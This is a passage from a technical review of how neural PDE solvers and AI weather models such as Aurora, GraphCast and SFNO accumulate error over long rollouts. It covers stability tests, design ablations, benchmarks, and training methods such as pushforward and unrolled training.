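where $\hat u$ is the prediction, $u$ the real weather, $c$ the normal value for the time of year, and the bar an average over the globe. The ratio is near one if the predicted weather departs from normal about as much as real weather does. If a model is stuck in January, the ratio rises as summer approaches. To choose a limit, Lehmann and colleagues shifted real weather records by 30 days in either direction and took the highest ratio that resulted. A model has lost the seasonal cycle once it stays above that limit for 15 days.

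The third test measures the energy in waves shorter than 400 km. A model fails if this energy stays above its 1990–2019 maximum in ERA5 for more than 30 days.

These are the days to failure for the temperature two metres above the ground, where a dash means no failure within 730 days:

| Model | Blow-up | Seasonal cycle lost | Too much fine-scale energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – | – |
| SFNO | – | – | – |
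| DLESyM | – | – | – |
| Pangu-Weather | – | 126 | – |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 | 37 |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 | 226 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 | 12 |

SFNO is a version of the FNO designed for a sphere, and AIFS is the European weather centre's model. The results depend on the variable. In AIFS, the height of the 500 hPa pressure level (about 5.5 km up) blew up near the poles after 21 days, while the near-surface wind never did. Aurora never blew up, but its humidity at 100 hPa, high in the atmosphere, lost the seasonal cycle after 161 days.

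The results also depend somewhat on the start date. Over ten start dates, GraphCast's near-surface temperature blew up after 305 days on average, with a standard deviation of 113 days. SFNO did not blow up in the run shown in the table, but its temperature at 100 hPa blew up in runs from some other start dates.

In GraphCast and AIFS, the excess energy appeared first in short waves and then spread to medium ones. In SFNO and DLESyM, the 500 hPa height exceeded the limit after 142 and 14 days respectively, but the excess stayed at small scales. SFNO's result also depends on the 400 km cutoff. It would have failed after 5 days with a cutoff of 250 km and passed with one of 500 km.

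None of the three tests detects smoothing, because the energy test has only an upper limit. Pangu-Weather passed it for every variable, even though its rollout settled into a global state that no longer changed.

The tests can also miss a steady bias. SFNO's near-surface temperature passed all three, but in a separate rollout the model was far too cold over the Amazon. Lehmann and colleagues counted the days on which the region's lowest temperature was in the coldest tenth for the time of year. Of the 1,461 days from 2021 through 2024, there were 124 such days in ERA5 and 1,177 in SFNO's rollout.

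The comparison doesn't show why the models behave as they do, because they differ in many ways. They have between 3.5 million and 4.7 billion weights, predict different variables and have different designs. DLESyM, one of the three that passed, also has a much coarser grid than most of the others. Many of the models were built for forecasts of up to about two weeks, so a two-year rollout is far outside their intended use.

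### Recovery from noise, and from a picture of a cat

Lehmann and colleagues also started rollouts from weather with random noise added. The noise in each variable was as strong as that variable's variation, so the inputs were unlike anything in the training data. They compared each noisy rollout with one from the clean starting state.

The difference between the two rollouts levelled off for Aurora, SFNO and Pangu-Weather, but soon grew exponentially for GraphCast. Aurora and SFNO returned to realistic weather, whereas Pangu-Weather removed much of the noise but settled into unrealistic fields. In the first ten days, the difference typically shrank as the model removed noise, then grew as the rollouts developed different weather.

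Lehmann and colleagues replaced all of Aurora's surface and atmospheric variables with a picture of a cat. After about 50 steps, or 12 days, the model was producing realistic weather for the season.

The picture contains no information about the weather, so this could not be a correct forecast. Aurora still received the date and fixed maps of land, soil type and mountains. When Lehmann and colleagues replaced the fixed maps with noise, the rollouts did not recover. They also gave Aurora the weather of 1 January with the date set to 1 June, and the rollout moved to June weather within days.

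Aurora was not simply replaying its training data. Five rollouts from different random noise produced five different weather sequences. Lehmann and colleagues also checked for copying by looking for states that were much closer to one training state than to any other, and found none.

In these results, Aurora's states became more like real weather with each step, even from inputs far outside the training data. This is the opposite of the feedback argument for failing rollouts, in which each unfamiliar state leads to a less familiar one.

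However, a strong pull towards realistic states can also erase real differences between two starting states. Lehmann and colleagues link the early shrinking of the noise to the missing butterfly effect in such models.

Resistance to random noise is also distinct from resistance to a model's own errors. When the noise was ten times stronger, the difference levelled off for AIFS but grew rapidly for SFNO, yet SFNO was much more stable in ordinary rollouts. A model's own errors have a structure that random noise lacks, and they recur at every step, whereas the noise was added only once.

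### Which design choices mattered

To look for causes, Lehmann and colleagues trained small versions of Aurora and SFNO from scratch, changed one feature at a time and ran four-year rollouts. The small Aurora has 113 million weights instead of 1.3 billion, and the small SFNO has 97 million. Before any changes, both kept a realistic seasonal cycle in near-surface temperature.

A skip connection carries data from an earlier point in a network directly to a later one. Without the long skip connections, near-surface temperature lost its seasonal cycle after 8 days in the small Aurora and after 78 days in the small SFNO. Yet removing them raised the one-step validation error, which a developer would normally check, by only about 11% in Aurora and 5% in SFNO.

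Changing the prediction target had opposite effects on the two models. Both normally predict the next state itself (an absolute target). With a residual target, they predict the change from the present state to the next. This change made the small Aurora blow up, after 72 days for near-surface temperature, while the small SFNO became more accurate in both its short forecasts and its seasonal cycle.

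Many other changes to the small Aurora made little difference, including changes to how it divides up the map and how it keeps internal values in range, and a cut from 13 atmospheric levels to 3. Layer width did matter. A version half as wide lost the seasonal cycle in near-surface temperature after 67 days, while a shallower version at full width kept it. A version without the date as an input stayed stable but did not produce a seasonal cycle.

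For stable and realistic rollouts, Lehmann and colleagues recommend the date as an input, long skip connections, absolute targets and a large enough network. The case for absolute targets is the weakest, because the evidence comes from only one of the two models and the other did better without them. They also report only one training run for each setting, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

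### Predicting the next state or the change

The small Aurora's result seems to contradict the case for integration-constrained models, which predict a rate of change. In Ainslie and colleagues' study, these models accumulated error far more slowly than direct-step models. *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* likewise reports that predicting changes made long rollouts substantially more stable.

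The length of the time step is one possible explanation. In Ainslie and colleagues' chaotic equation, a small error takes nearly 8,000 of their steps to double under the true dynamics, so a good solver should do little more than copy the present state and add a small correction. In the atmosphere, all but the smallest errors double in roughly a day, or four six-hour steps, and the weather changes noticeably from one step to the next.

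Zhou and Barati Farimani (2024), in *Predicting Change, Not States*, tested the effect of step length. They trained some networks to predict the next state and others to predict the current rate of change, which a classical formula uses to advance the state. On advection and on a two-dimensional flow, longer steps made the rate-predicting networks less accurate and the state-predicting ones more accurate.

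The choice of formula mattered as well. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation with a step of 0.25, they counted how many steps each rollout stayed well correlated with the true solution:

| Method | FNO | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next state | 140 | 154 |
| Predict the rate, Euler's formula | 79 | 77 |
| Predict the rate, fourth-order Runge–Kutta | 198 | 175 |

Euler's formula treats the rate as constant throughout the step. The Runge–Kutta formula evaluates the network four times per step to allow for changes in the rate, so it is more accurate but takes about four times as long.

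This experiment does not settle the disagreement, however, because an instantaneous rate differs from a residual target. If the rate changes during a long step, Euler's formula gives the wrong answer even when the network predicts the starting rate perfectly. A residual target is the change over the whole step, so a network that predicted it perfectly would make no error at any step length. Ainslie and colleagues also trained their Euler models to match the next state, which lets the network learn the average rate over the step.

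Long steps could still cause trouble because a network that predicts changes copies the old state, including its errors, into the new one. To remove an error, it has to predict a change that cancels it, whereas a network that predicts the whole state can leave the error out. This could explain why the small Aurora needed an absolute target, and it would fit the finding that stable weather models remove noise, but Lehmann and colleagues did not test the explanation.

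Step length cannot be the whole explanation, because the small SFNO had the same six-hour step and training data, yet it improved with a residual target. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that it improved because its skip connection from input to output gives the end of the network direct access to the present state.

The type of network may also matter. Bangera and Gupta's networks all predict changes, but in one set of experiments their transformer magnified its own errors far more than their FNO did. The pattern is similar for Aurora, which is a transformer, and SFNO, which is related to the FNO, although Bangera and Gupta's networks were small and their equations one-dimensional.

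The published weather models do not divide neatly by target into stable and unstable ones either. Ainslie and colleagues class both FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather as predicting the next state, yet one blew up within two weeks and the other never did. They class GraphCast the same way, but according to Lehmann and colleagues, GraphCast and AIFS both predict changes, so the blow-ups in those two models are not evidence against absolute targets.

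A more direct test would be to train the small Aurora with residual targets at several step lengths. Lehmann and colleagues compared steps of 6 and 24 hours, but only with absolute targets, and both versions were stable.

### Short and long rollouts of the same solvers

Park and colleagues measured how much accuracy seven solvers lose over a rollout, across a wider range of physics. Five are foundation models that other researchers had already trained on many equations. Park and colleagues trained four of these (DPOT, GPhyT, Poseidon and Walrus) further on each new problem. They left the fifth, VICON, unchanged and included worked examples in its input. They trained the other two, an FNO and a DeepONet, from scratch on each problem.

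For the long-rollout comparison, they used six data sets: four flows around solid objects, a chemical reaction that forms patterns, and a flow carrying a dye-like substance. They trained each of the six trainable models on 1, 4, 16 and either 32 or 64 trajectories, which gave 144 combinations. For each one, they calculated the amplification

$$G = \frac{\text{average error over the full run}}{\text{average error over frames 10 to 20}}.$$

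The median amplification was 2.04, and the error was larger over the full run in all but four cases. The number of cases with a VRMSE below one, the score of a constant field with the right mean, fell from 104 to 53, and no case moved from above one to below it. No case had a VRMSE above 10 in frames 10 to 20, but twelve did over the full run, the largest being about $10^{12}$.

All twelve extreme failures came from GPhyT (seven) or DPOT (five), with 16 or fewer training trajectories. They are therefore better evidence about adapting these two models with little data than about foundation models in general. VRMSE stayed below one over the full run in 27 of 36 cases with the largest training sets and in 26 of 108 cases with the smaller sets.

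The foundation models still had an advantage. In 21 of 24 combinations of data set and training size, at least one of the four beat both the FNO and the DeepONet over the full run, although comparing the best of four models with the best of two favours the larger group. The best available model can still produce an inaccurate rollout. Walrus had the lowest full-run error in 16 of the 24 combinations, but its median amplification was 2.70.

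### Why amplification alone misleads

These four examples all come from models trained on 64 trajectories:

| Model and problem | VRMSE, frames 10–20 | VRMSE, full run | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNO, flow past a cylinder | 0.0043 | 0.0147 | 3.4 |
| GPhyT, flow past a cylinder | 0.0054 | 0.691 | 128 |
| DPOT, chemical reaction | 0.0233 | 0.0298 | 1.3 |
| DeepONet, chemical reaction | 1.216 | 1.234 | 1.02 |

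The DeepONet's error was already large at the start, so it had the lowest amplification and the least useful predictions. The FNO's error more than tripled but was still tiny. VICON's median amplification was only 1.38, also because its error started large, and its full-run error was above one on all six data sets.

Unless a rollout blows up, its error eventually levels off, so a small initial error can grow by a larger factor than a large one. This may be why the median amplification was higher with the largest training sets (2.91) than across all the sets (2.04), even though more data generally made the rollouts more accurate. Amplification is therefore useful only alongside the two errors it compares.

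Models with similar errors in a short test can also have very different errors over a long rollout. On the cylinder flow, the FNO and GPhyT were almost equally accurate in frames 10 to 20, but over the full run GPhyT's error was 47 times larger than the FNO's.

Amplification also does not separate the growth a model adds from the growth that comes from the physics, which Park and colleagues did not measure. It is not a growth rate per step either, because the full run includes the early frames and covers 91 frames on five data sets and 46 on the sixth.

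The benchmark compares complete systems, so it cannot isolate the effect of pretraining. The models range from 68 million to 1.3 billion weights and differ in how many past frames they take as input and how many frames they output per call. Walrus was also trained on a different selection of trajectories from the others. DPOT's pretraining data came partly from the collections that supplied two of the test problems, which may have helped it on those problems. The four flows around objects test each model at the lowest and highest Reynolds numbers, outside the range of its new training data, so some of the error there may come from the unfamiliar Reynolds numbers rather than from the length of the rollout.

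### What a low one-step error can hide

Even frames 10 to 20 cover a short rollout, whereas a one-step error covers none at all.

One-step error and rollout error can rank models in opposite orders. *Cellular Sheaf Neural Operators for Structure-Preserving Surrogate Modeling of Constrained PDEs* (2026) tests its own model alongside an FNO and a U-Net on simulations of a magnetised fluid.

The U-Net had the lowest one-step error in this comparison but the highest rollout error. At the last step, its relative error was 0.90, compared with 0.63 for the FNO and 0.59 for the new design.

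A small one-step error can also grow quickly. One of Bangera and Gupta's solvers for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation had a one-step error of 0.4%, but its error passed 50% within four steps. For the error to grow that fast under the geometric formula for accumulated error, each step must multiply the existing error by about 4.6.

Thümmler and Kuroda compared 14 networks for their star simulation and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between error on held-out data and the number of steps before a crash. This came from differences between families of networks, and when they controlled for family, the correlation was −0.04. Retraining the same network from different random starting weights also changed the number of steps before a crash, so a fair comparison needs more than one training run per network.

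One-step error still carries some information, as it did early in Ainslie and colleagues' rollouts. Early accuracy also helps somewhat to rank models. In Park and colleagues' comparisons, 256 of 360 pairs of models had the same order in the short and full runs.

A solver with low rollout error can still fail later. In *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ran several solvers on a chaotic two-dimensional flow. An FNO had the lowest error for the first 100 steps, but some of its runs began to blow up after step 140. This happened in only 3 of 48 test cases, but in the worst case, 50 of 256 runs from nearly identical starting states blew up.

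To find out what distinguished those 50 runs, Li and colleagues ran a trusted solver for one step from each predicted state, which separates the network's new error $r$ from the old error $h$ carried forward by the physics. The squared total error is then

$$\|e_{n+1}\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \|r\|^2 + 2\,\langle h, r\rangle .$$

The last term is negative when the new error points against the old one, so a large new error can partly cancel the old error and leave the total small. The true physics can also shrink the old error for a while. Between steps 60 and 100, the runs that later blew up had almost the same total error as the others, but their new errors were consistently larger.

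A one-step test on true states would not have distinguished these runs, since they all used the same network and started from nearly the same state. The difference appeared only when Li and colleagues measured the network's error on its own predictions. Their results come from one type of flow. The measurement also needs a trusted solver, so it is more useful for studying a network than for using the network to replace that solver.

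### Choosing which version of a network to keep

During training, developers save copies of the network's weights, called checkpoints. They usually keep the one with the lowest one-step error on validation data, as *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (2026) does. In Park and colleagues' benchmark, the checkpoint was chosen this way for five of the six trained models. This rule may discard a checkpoint that would have produced better rollouts.

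Checkpoints from a single training run can behave quite differently. *HERO* (2026) compares them over 200-step rollouts and finds that errors develop differently in earlier checkpoints than in the final one, so the earlier checkpoints are not just weaker versions of it. Lehmann and colleagues found that the error in the small Aurora's seasonal cycle generally fell during training but could change considerably from one checkpoint to the next. One-step error fell steadily and was only moderately correlated with seasonal accuracy. None of the checkpoints they tested from the unmodified small models blew up, so in these models the choice of checkpoint affected realism more than stability.

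One-step and rollout errors can move in opposite directions. *Small Models, Strong Priors* reports that further training on rollouts made one-step predictions worse while lowering the rollout error. Choosing a checkpoint by one-step error could therefore lose some of the benefit of that training.

Developers can instead choose a checkpoint by the quality the user needs, as *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) does for a climate model. The model's main version first trains on single steps for 150 passes through the data. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss then trains on rollouts for 20 more passes. After each of those 20, the developers measure how far a long rollout departs from the real long-term climate, and they keep the checkpoint with the smallest bias.

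It is not clear how much choosing a checkpoint by rollout error helps in general. Walrus was the only model in Park and colleagues' benchmark chosen this way, and its errors still grew substantially. But Walrus also differs from the other models in size, design and pretraining, so the effect of the selection rule cannot be isolated from the benchmark. Park and colleagues suggest checking several rollout lengths, because a checkpoint chosen for one length may do poorly at another.

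Rollout-based selection also takes more computation and can make the chosen model look more accurate than it is. If scores vary by chance between checkpoints, the best score among 20 will be partly due to luck. A fair estimate of the chosen model's accuracy therefore requires rollouts that were not used to select it.

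## Training a solver on its own output

Choosing a checkpoint by its rollouts only selects among networks that training has already produced. A developer can also change the training so that some of the network's inputs are its own predictions instead of true states. The idea comes from robotics and language modelling, where programs that learn from correct examples also accumulate errors when they run on their own output.

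### Learning from an expert's record

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions, such as a driver's steering. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the cost of its mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the program steers wrongly at one step in 1,000 in the situations that the expert met. On a drive of 100 steps, one might expect 0.1 wrong steps. But a single mistake can put the car somewhere the expert never went, and the program may then get every later step wrong. With an error rate $\varepsilon$ and $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is about

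$$\varepsilon\,\bigl(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\bigr) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

which is 5 instead of 0.1. A neural solver can do even worse, because each wrong step of the drive counts only once, while a solver's error can also grow in size.

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy in 2011 called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The program drives, the expert labels each situation the program reached with the right decision, and the program trains again with these examples added. If the expert could recover from the program's mistakes with little added error, the total error grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

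Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies a similar idea to sentences. At each position during training, the network receives either the true previous word or its own prediction, chosen at random, and the predictions become more frequent as training goes on. The target is always the recorded next word, even if it no longer fits after the word the network chose.

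Data as Demonstrator (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, also 2015) adapted DAgger to time series. It runs the model alongside a recorded trajectory, pairs each predicted state with the true state one step later, and retrains with these pairs added to the training data. It needs no expert because the recording provides the training targets.

### What the recorded target teaches

Most training methods for neural solvers use the recording in the same way. The input is a true state plus some error, $u_n + e$, and the target is the true next state $u_{n+1}$. For a small $e$, the prediction misses the target by

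$$d_n + J_n e,$$

where $d_n$ is the one-step error and $J_n$ the update Jacobian. These are the two terms of the error recursion, so training on such inputs reduces the propagated error as well as the one-step error. The main difference between the methods is where $e$ comes from:

| Training method | Error $e$ in the input |
|---|---|
| One-step training | none |
| Noise on the inputs | random noise |
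| Pushforward trick | the network's latest one-step error |
| Unrolled training | the error accumulated over several steps |

DAgger's expert would correspond to a trusted solver that starts from the wrong state $u_n + e$ and computes the next state. The miss would then be $d_n + (J_n - K_n)e$, where $K_n$ is the Jacobian of the true flow map, and the network would learn to stretch errors exactly as the true flow map does. With the recorded target, the network instead learns to remove errors, which is better than passing them on, and training needs no further solver runs.

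However, a network can only learn to remove errors that distinguish its input from a true state. If no true state contains a faint zigzag, the network can learn to delete one. If the error is a slightly misplaced wave, the input still looks like a true state, and another training example may contain the same wave in the same place with a different target. Nothing in the input then indicates that the wave should be moved back.

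### Noise on the inputs

The simplest method adds random noise to each training input and leaves the target alone. If the noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ at every grid point, the average loss for a small $\sigma$ is approximately

$$\|d_n\|^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} (J_n)_{ij}^2 .$$

Noise therefore acts like a penalty on the size of the Jacobian's entries, without requiring the Jacobian itself. It needs almost no extra memory or time.

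The penalty reduces one-step accuracy because it applies in every direction, including those in which the true next state does depend on the present one. For a linear network that treats each wave separately, the best response to noisy inputs is the true response multiplied by $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, where $s$ is the wave's standard deviation in the training data. With $\sigma = 0.01$, a wave with $s = 1$ keeps 99.99% of its strength, but a wave with $s = 0.001$ keeps only 1%. The network blurs away the faint waves because they are much weaker than the noise. A nonlinear network can do better if the faint waves can be inferred from the strong ones.

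Brandstetter and colleagues tested noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ on Burgers' equation without diffusion. They measured how long a rollout ran before its average error passed 10% of the largest true value. Noise made the rollouts more stable but less accurate, and they passed that threshold sooner than rollouts without noise. But noise did help in Cai and Lin's regional weather model. The best amount of noise presumably depends on the size of the network's errors and on how much faint structure matters.

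### The pushforward trick

Brandstetter and colleagues proposed using the network's own error in place of random noise. One training step of their pushforward trick works as follows:

1. Take a true state $u_{n-1}$ and run the network once to get $\hat u_n$.
2. Stop the gradient there, so that training treats $\hat u_n$ as fixed data.
3. Run the network again from $\hat u_n$ and compare the result with the true state $u_{n+1}$.
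4. Add this loss to the ordinary one-step loss and update the weights.

The error in $\hat u_n$ is the one-step error $d_{n-1}$, so the added loss is about $\|d_n + J_n d_{n-1}\|^2$. This loss reduces the network's response to the errors it makes, without penalizing its response in other directions. It resembles the Jacobian-based loss of Ainslie and colleagues, but runs the network a second time instead of computing the Jacobian.

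The extra run stores no intermediate values, so training needs about as much memory as one-step training. Keeping the one-step loss in the total limits the drop in one-step accuracy, although reducing one term may still increase the other. The main limitation is that the input error comes from only one step, and the error accumulated over 50 steps of a rollout may look quite different.

In the Burgers test, networks trained with the trick lasted much longer than those trained without it. Brandstetter and colleagues also found it important to stop the gradient. They were not sure why, but suggested that if the gradient passes through both runs, the network makes the error in $\hat u_n$ too small to learn from. However, the trick brought no gain in the PDE-Refiner experiments.

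### Several frames per call

Brandstetter and colleagues combined the trick with temporal bundling, their name for predicting several frames in one call. With bundling, the error recursion applies fewer times.

It doesn't reduce the growth that comes from the physics. If an error grows by a factor $a$ per frame, it grows by $a^K$ over a call that covers $K$ frames. Putting this into the geometric formula for accumulated error shows that bundling lowers the bound if

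$$\varepsilon_K < \varepsilon\,\frac{a^K - 1}{a - 1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error of a one-frame call and $\varepsilon_K$ the error at the end of a $K$-frame call. The right-hand side is the bound for a rollout of $K$ single frames, so bundling pays off when one long jump is more accurate than that. At $a = 1.05$ and $K = 20$, the long jump can have 33 times the error of a single frame and still be worthwhile. The cost in memory is small, since only the network's output gets larger.

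On the Burgers problem with 100 grid points, an FNO trained on rollouts had an accumulated error of 11.93, compared with 0.54 for an FNO trained with both pushforward and bundling. On a mixture of equations, the error fell less, from 10.16 to 5.69. This comparison does not show how much each trick contributed, and it covers only 250 steps, the length of the training trajectories. In rollouts four times as long, the predictions of Brandstetter and colleagues' own solver increasingly diverged from the truth after about twice the training horizon.

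### Unrolled training, with and without gradients

Unrolled training runs the network for $m$ steps from a true state and adds up the errors along the way:

$$L = \sum_{s=1}^{m} \|\hat u_{n+s} - u_{n+s}\|^2 .$$

There are two ways to compute the gradient of this loss. Starting from a true state, the error after two steps is approximately $e_2 = d_1 + J_1 d_0$. If training stops the gradient between steps, it treats $d_0$ as fixed and can reduce $e_2$ only by changing $d_1$ and $J_1$. The network then learns from pairs of a predicted state and the true next state, as in Data as Demonstrator. If the gradient passes through both steps, training can also reduce $e_2$ by changing $d_0$. The network can then learn to avoid errors that later steps would magnify, even if they are small at first.

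Computing the full gradient requires the intermediate values of all $m$ network calls, so memory grows with the length of the rollout. Without gradients between steps, a program can process the calls one at a time and keep memory near the one-step level. The full gradient also contains products of Jacobians, the same products that magnify errors in a rollout. In a chaotic system, these products grow exponentially with $m$, and the gradient eventually becomes too large to be useful.

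### A comparison of the three kinds of training

*Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (List, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares networks trained on single steps, on rollouts without gradients between steps, and on rollouts with those gradients, to measure how much each part of unrolled training contributes. All three kinds of training used the same architectures, data and random seeds. List, Chen and colleagues typically trained 8 to 20 networks for each setting, and more than 3,000 in all. The test problems included the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and several fluid flows.

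Their best-known figures are a 33% reduction in error from training on rollouts without gradients and a further 15% from adding the gradients. These figures come from hybrid solvers, in which a crude classical solver takes each step and a network corrects the result. For neural solvers that work alone, both gains were larger:

| Type of solver | Rollouts without gradients | Adding the gradients |
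|---|---|---|
| Network correcting a classical solver | 33% | a further 15% |
| Network alone | 41% | a further 30% |

List and colleagues also describe the total gain for hybrid solvers as 92%, which is probably the same result stated another way. Cutting an error by 48% leaves 52% of it, so the original error was 92% larger than the new one.

Their error measure uses squared differences, so the percentage reductions are larger than they would be for the relative $L_2$ error. A 33% cut in squared error corresponds to a cut of about 18% in the unsquared error, and a 41% cut to about 23%.

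List and colleagues attribute the 33% to reduced distribution shift, since the network trains on states like those in its own rollouts. This is plausible, but the network could also have learned to remove errors that the physics would have preserved, because its target was the recorded next state. A fourth kind of training, in which a trusted solver computes the target from each prediction, could separate the two effects. Seeing more examples does not explain the 33%, at least on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, where giving one-step training larger batches to make up the difference did not help.

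Smaller networks working alone did best without gradients between steps, while larger ones did best with them. List and colleagues conclude that gradients matter less for networks working alone than for hybrid solvers, although their averages of 30% and 15% suggest the opposite.

Most of these tests were short. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, errors were measured over 12 steps, about one Lyapunov time. A longer test on the same equation counted the steps before the solution blew up, up to a limit of 1,000. Networks trained on single steps were the most likely to become unstable. Those trained with full gradients lasted longest, and the large ones came close to the limit.

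### How far to unroll

Longer training rollouts are not always better. List and colleagues took a network already trained on single steps of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and continued its training with different rollout lengths $m$. When gradients did not flow between steps, the results improved up to $m = 6$ and then quickly got worse. When they did, training remained stable up to about $m = 18$, somewhat more than one Lyapunov time.

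The earlier failure without gradients occurred because stopping the gradient discards most of its terms in a long rollout. The full gradient of an $m$-step rollout has $m(m+1)/2$ terms, one for each effect of a network call on its own output or a later one. Stopping the gradient keeps only $m$ of them, which is 3 of 6 at $m = 3$ but 18 of 171 at $m = 18$. The missing terms include those with the longest products of Jacobians. Without them, the weights move in a direction that may not reduce the loss.

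Starting training with long rollouts is also a problem because an untrained network's predictions quickly become meaningless. List and colleagues therefore recommend a curriculum that starts with single steps and then increases $m$, for example from 1 to 2 to 4, while lowering the learning rate.

A curriculum may also explain the disagreement about stopping gradients. When List and colleagues trained on six-step rollouts from the start, ignoring the first step's loss and gradient helped slightly, in line with Brandstetter and colleagues' finding. With a curriculum, the full gradient gave the best results. So stopping the gradient may help mainly while the network's predictions are still poor.

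Unrolling takes more computation than training on single steps. For one graph-based neural solver of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, training took 28 minutes on single steps, 64 minutes on rollouts without gradients and 67 minutes on rollouts with them. For a hybrid solver of a two-dimensional turbulent flow, the times were 3.6, 10 and 16 hours. A developer could instead spend the extra time training several one-step networks and keeping the best. In List and colleagues' tests, the best of 8 or 20 one-step networks sometimes matched the networks trained on rollouts, but in many cases the average network trained with full gradients was as good or better.

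### Does recurrent training make error growth linear?

In *Recurrent Neural Operators*, Ye, Zhang and Wang (2025) make the stronger claim that unrolled training with gradients, which they call recurrent training, reduces the worst-case growth of error from exponential to linear.

Their solver uses Euler's formula with a learned rate of change $G$. Let $D$ be the true rate, $C$ a limit on how sharply $G$ responds to its input, and $T$ the total time. For a network trained on single steps, they bound the rollout error by

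$$e^{CT}\|e_0\| + \frac{e^{CT}-1}{C}\,\bigl(\varepsilon + O(\Delta t)\bigr),$$

and for one trained recurrently by

$$\|e_0\| + T\,\bigl(\varepsilon + O(\Delta t)\bigr).$$

With an exact starting state and $CT = 5$, the exponential bound is about 29 times the linear one.

The two proofs make different assumptions, however. For one-step training, $\varepsilon$ limits the error of the learned rate at true states:

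$$\|G(u_n) - D(u_n)\| \le \varepsilon .$$

For recurrent training, it limits the difference between the learned rate at the predicted state and the true rate at the true state:

$$\|G(\hat u_n) - D(u_n)\| \le \varepsilon .$$

The recurrent assumption rules out the effect that causes exponential growth, because it keeps the learned rate within $\varepsilon$ of the correct one however wrong the input is. Each step then adds at most $\varepsilon\,\Delta t$ plus a small discretisation error, so the total error grows at most linearly. Ye and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that recurrent training keeps the rate this close. A network trained on single steps would have the same linear bound if it met the assumption, and a recurrently trained network that did not meet it would have only the exponential bound.

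In a chaotic system, even a perfect solver ($G = D$) can fail to meet the assumption, because a small error in its starting state grows and the linear bound allows no such growth.

Within the trained window, the theorem adds little. Suppose training brings every predicted state to within $\delta$ of the truth. This implies only that the learned rate is within about $2\delta/\Delta t$ of the correct one. Over a window of ten steps, the theorem then bounds the error by about $20\delta$, which is weaker than the known bound of $\delta$.

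The training loss includes no states beyond the window, so it gives no reason to expect the assumption to hold there. The general error bound again grows exponentially, starting from the solver's error at the end of the window.

### What recurrent training achieved in the tests

Ye and colleagues' experiments do test longer rollouts. They trained on 10 steps and measured the error after 50, for four equations and two architectures. One architecture was the FNO and the other was the multigrid neural operator (MgNO), which passes information between coarse and fine grids. The Allen–Cahn and Cahn–Hilliard equations describe how a mixture separates into distinct regions. These are the average relative errors at step 50:

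| Equation | MgNO, one-step | MgNO, recurrent | FNO, one-step | FNO, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.0058 | 0.0006 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| Cahn–Hilliard | 0.0034 | 0.0029 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow) | 0.14 | 0.089 | 240 | 0.37 |

Recurrent training clearly helped the MgNO on the heat and Allen–Cahn equations. On the other two equations, the improvement was smaller than the variation between the three training runs. The FNO benefited mainly on the fluid problem, where the one-step version blew up in at least one run. Recurrent training reduced the error there from 240 to 0.37, which is still large.

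The measured error growth does not match the theorem's pattern. Between steps 5 and 50 of the fluid problem, a tenfold increase in steps, the recurrent MgNO's error grew 26-fold, from 0.0034 to 0.089. The one-step MgNO's error grew about sixfold, from 0.022 to 0.14. The recurrent MgNO was still more accurate at both steps because its error started smaller. On the Allen–Cahn equation, the one-step MgNO's error did not grow.

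Ye and colleagues also cite a test with different time steps as support for the theorem. As they shortened the step from 0.4 to 0.1, the largest error fell roughly in proportion, then rose again at 0.05. But both bounds contain the same term for the time step, so this result is not evidence for one over the other.

On the Allen–Cahn equation, ten-step training of the MgNO took 34.5 GB of memory and 23.6 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 5.7 GB and 4.0 seconds for one-step training. Training over longer windows, up to 40 steps, lowered the error at step 50 but could raise it at the start of the rollout. Ye and colleagues attribute the higher early error to gradients that shrink as they pass back through many steps, so that the early predictions receive too little correction.

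### Aligning rollouts that begin at different times

*Same Target, Different Origins* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses rollouts in training without measuring the rollouts' prediction error. In a deterministic system, a simulation started at noon and one started from the true state at three o'clock should agree at six. A neural solver's rollouts usually don't, because the one started at noon has accumulated more error. The paper's method, Align Latent Rollout, trains the network to reduce this disagreement.

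It compares values inside the network. For an FNO with four main layers, these are the outputs of the second layer. Write $E$ for the part of the network up to that point. Training runs a short rollout of up to six steps from a true state and adds two terms to the ordinary one-step loss:

- The state term is $\|E(\hat u_n) - E(u_n)\|^2$, the difference between the internal values for a predicted state and for the true state at the same time.
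- The dynamics term applies the same small random change to both sets of internal values and penalises any difference in how they respond one step later.

The state term acts on the propagated error $f_\theta(\hat u_n) - f_\theta(u_n)$ halfway through the network. If the internal values match, the outputs match too, and the old error disappears. The dynamics term acts on how the Jacobian changes between true and predicted states, because a network may shrink errors near true states but magnify them near its own predictions. The one-step loss prevents the trivial solution in which $E$ ignores its input.

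These are the average relative errors for an FNO in rollouts of 19 to 29 steps:

| Problem | One-step training | With alignment | Unrolled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, higher viscosity | 0.0947 | 0.0670 | 0.2184 |
| Navier–Stokes, lower viscosity | 0.1004 | 0.0858 | 0.1682 |
| Shallow water | 0.0038 | 0.0027 | 0.0032 |
| Kolmogorov flow | 0.4095 | 0.2794 | 0.3445 |

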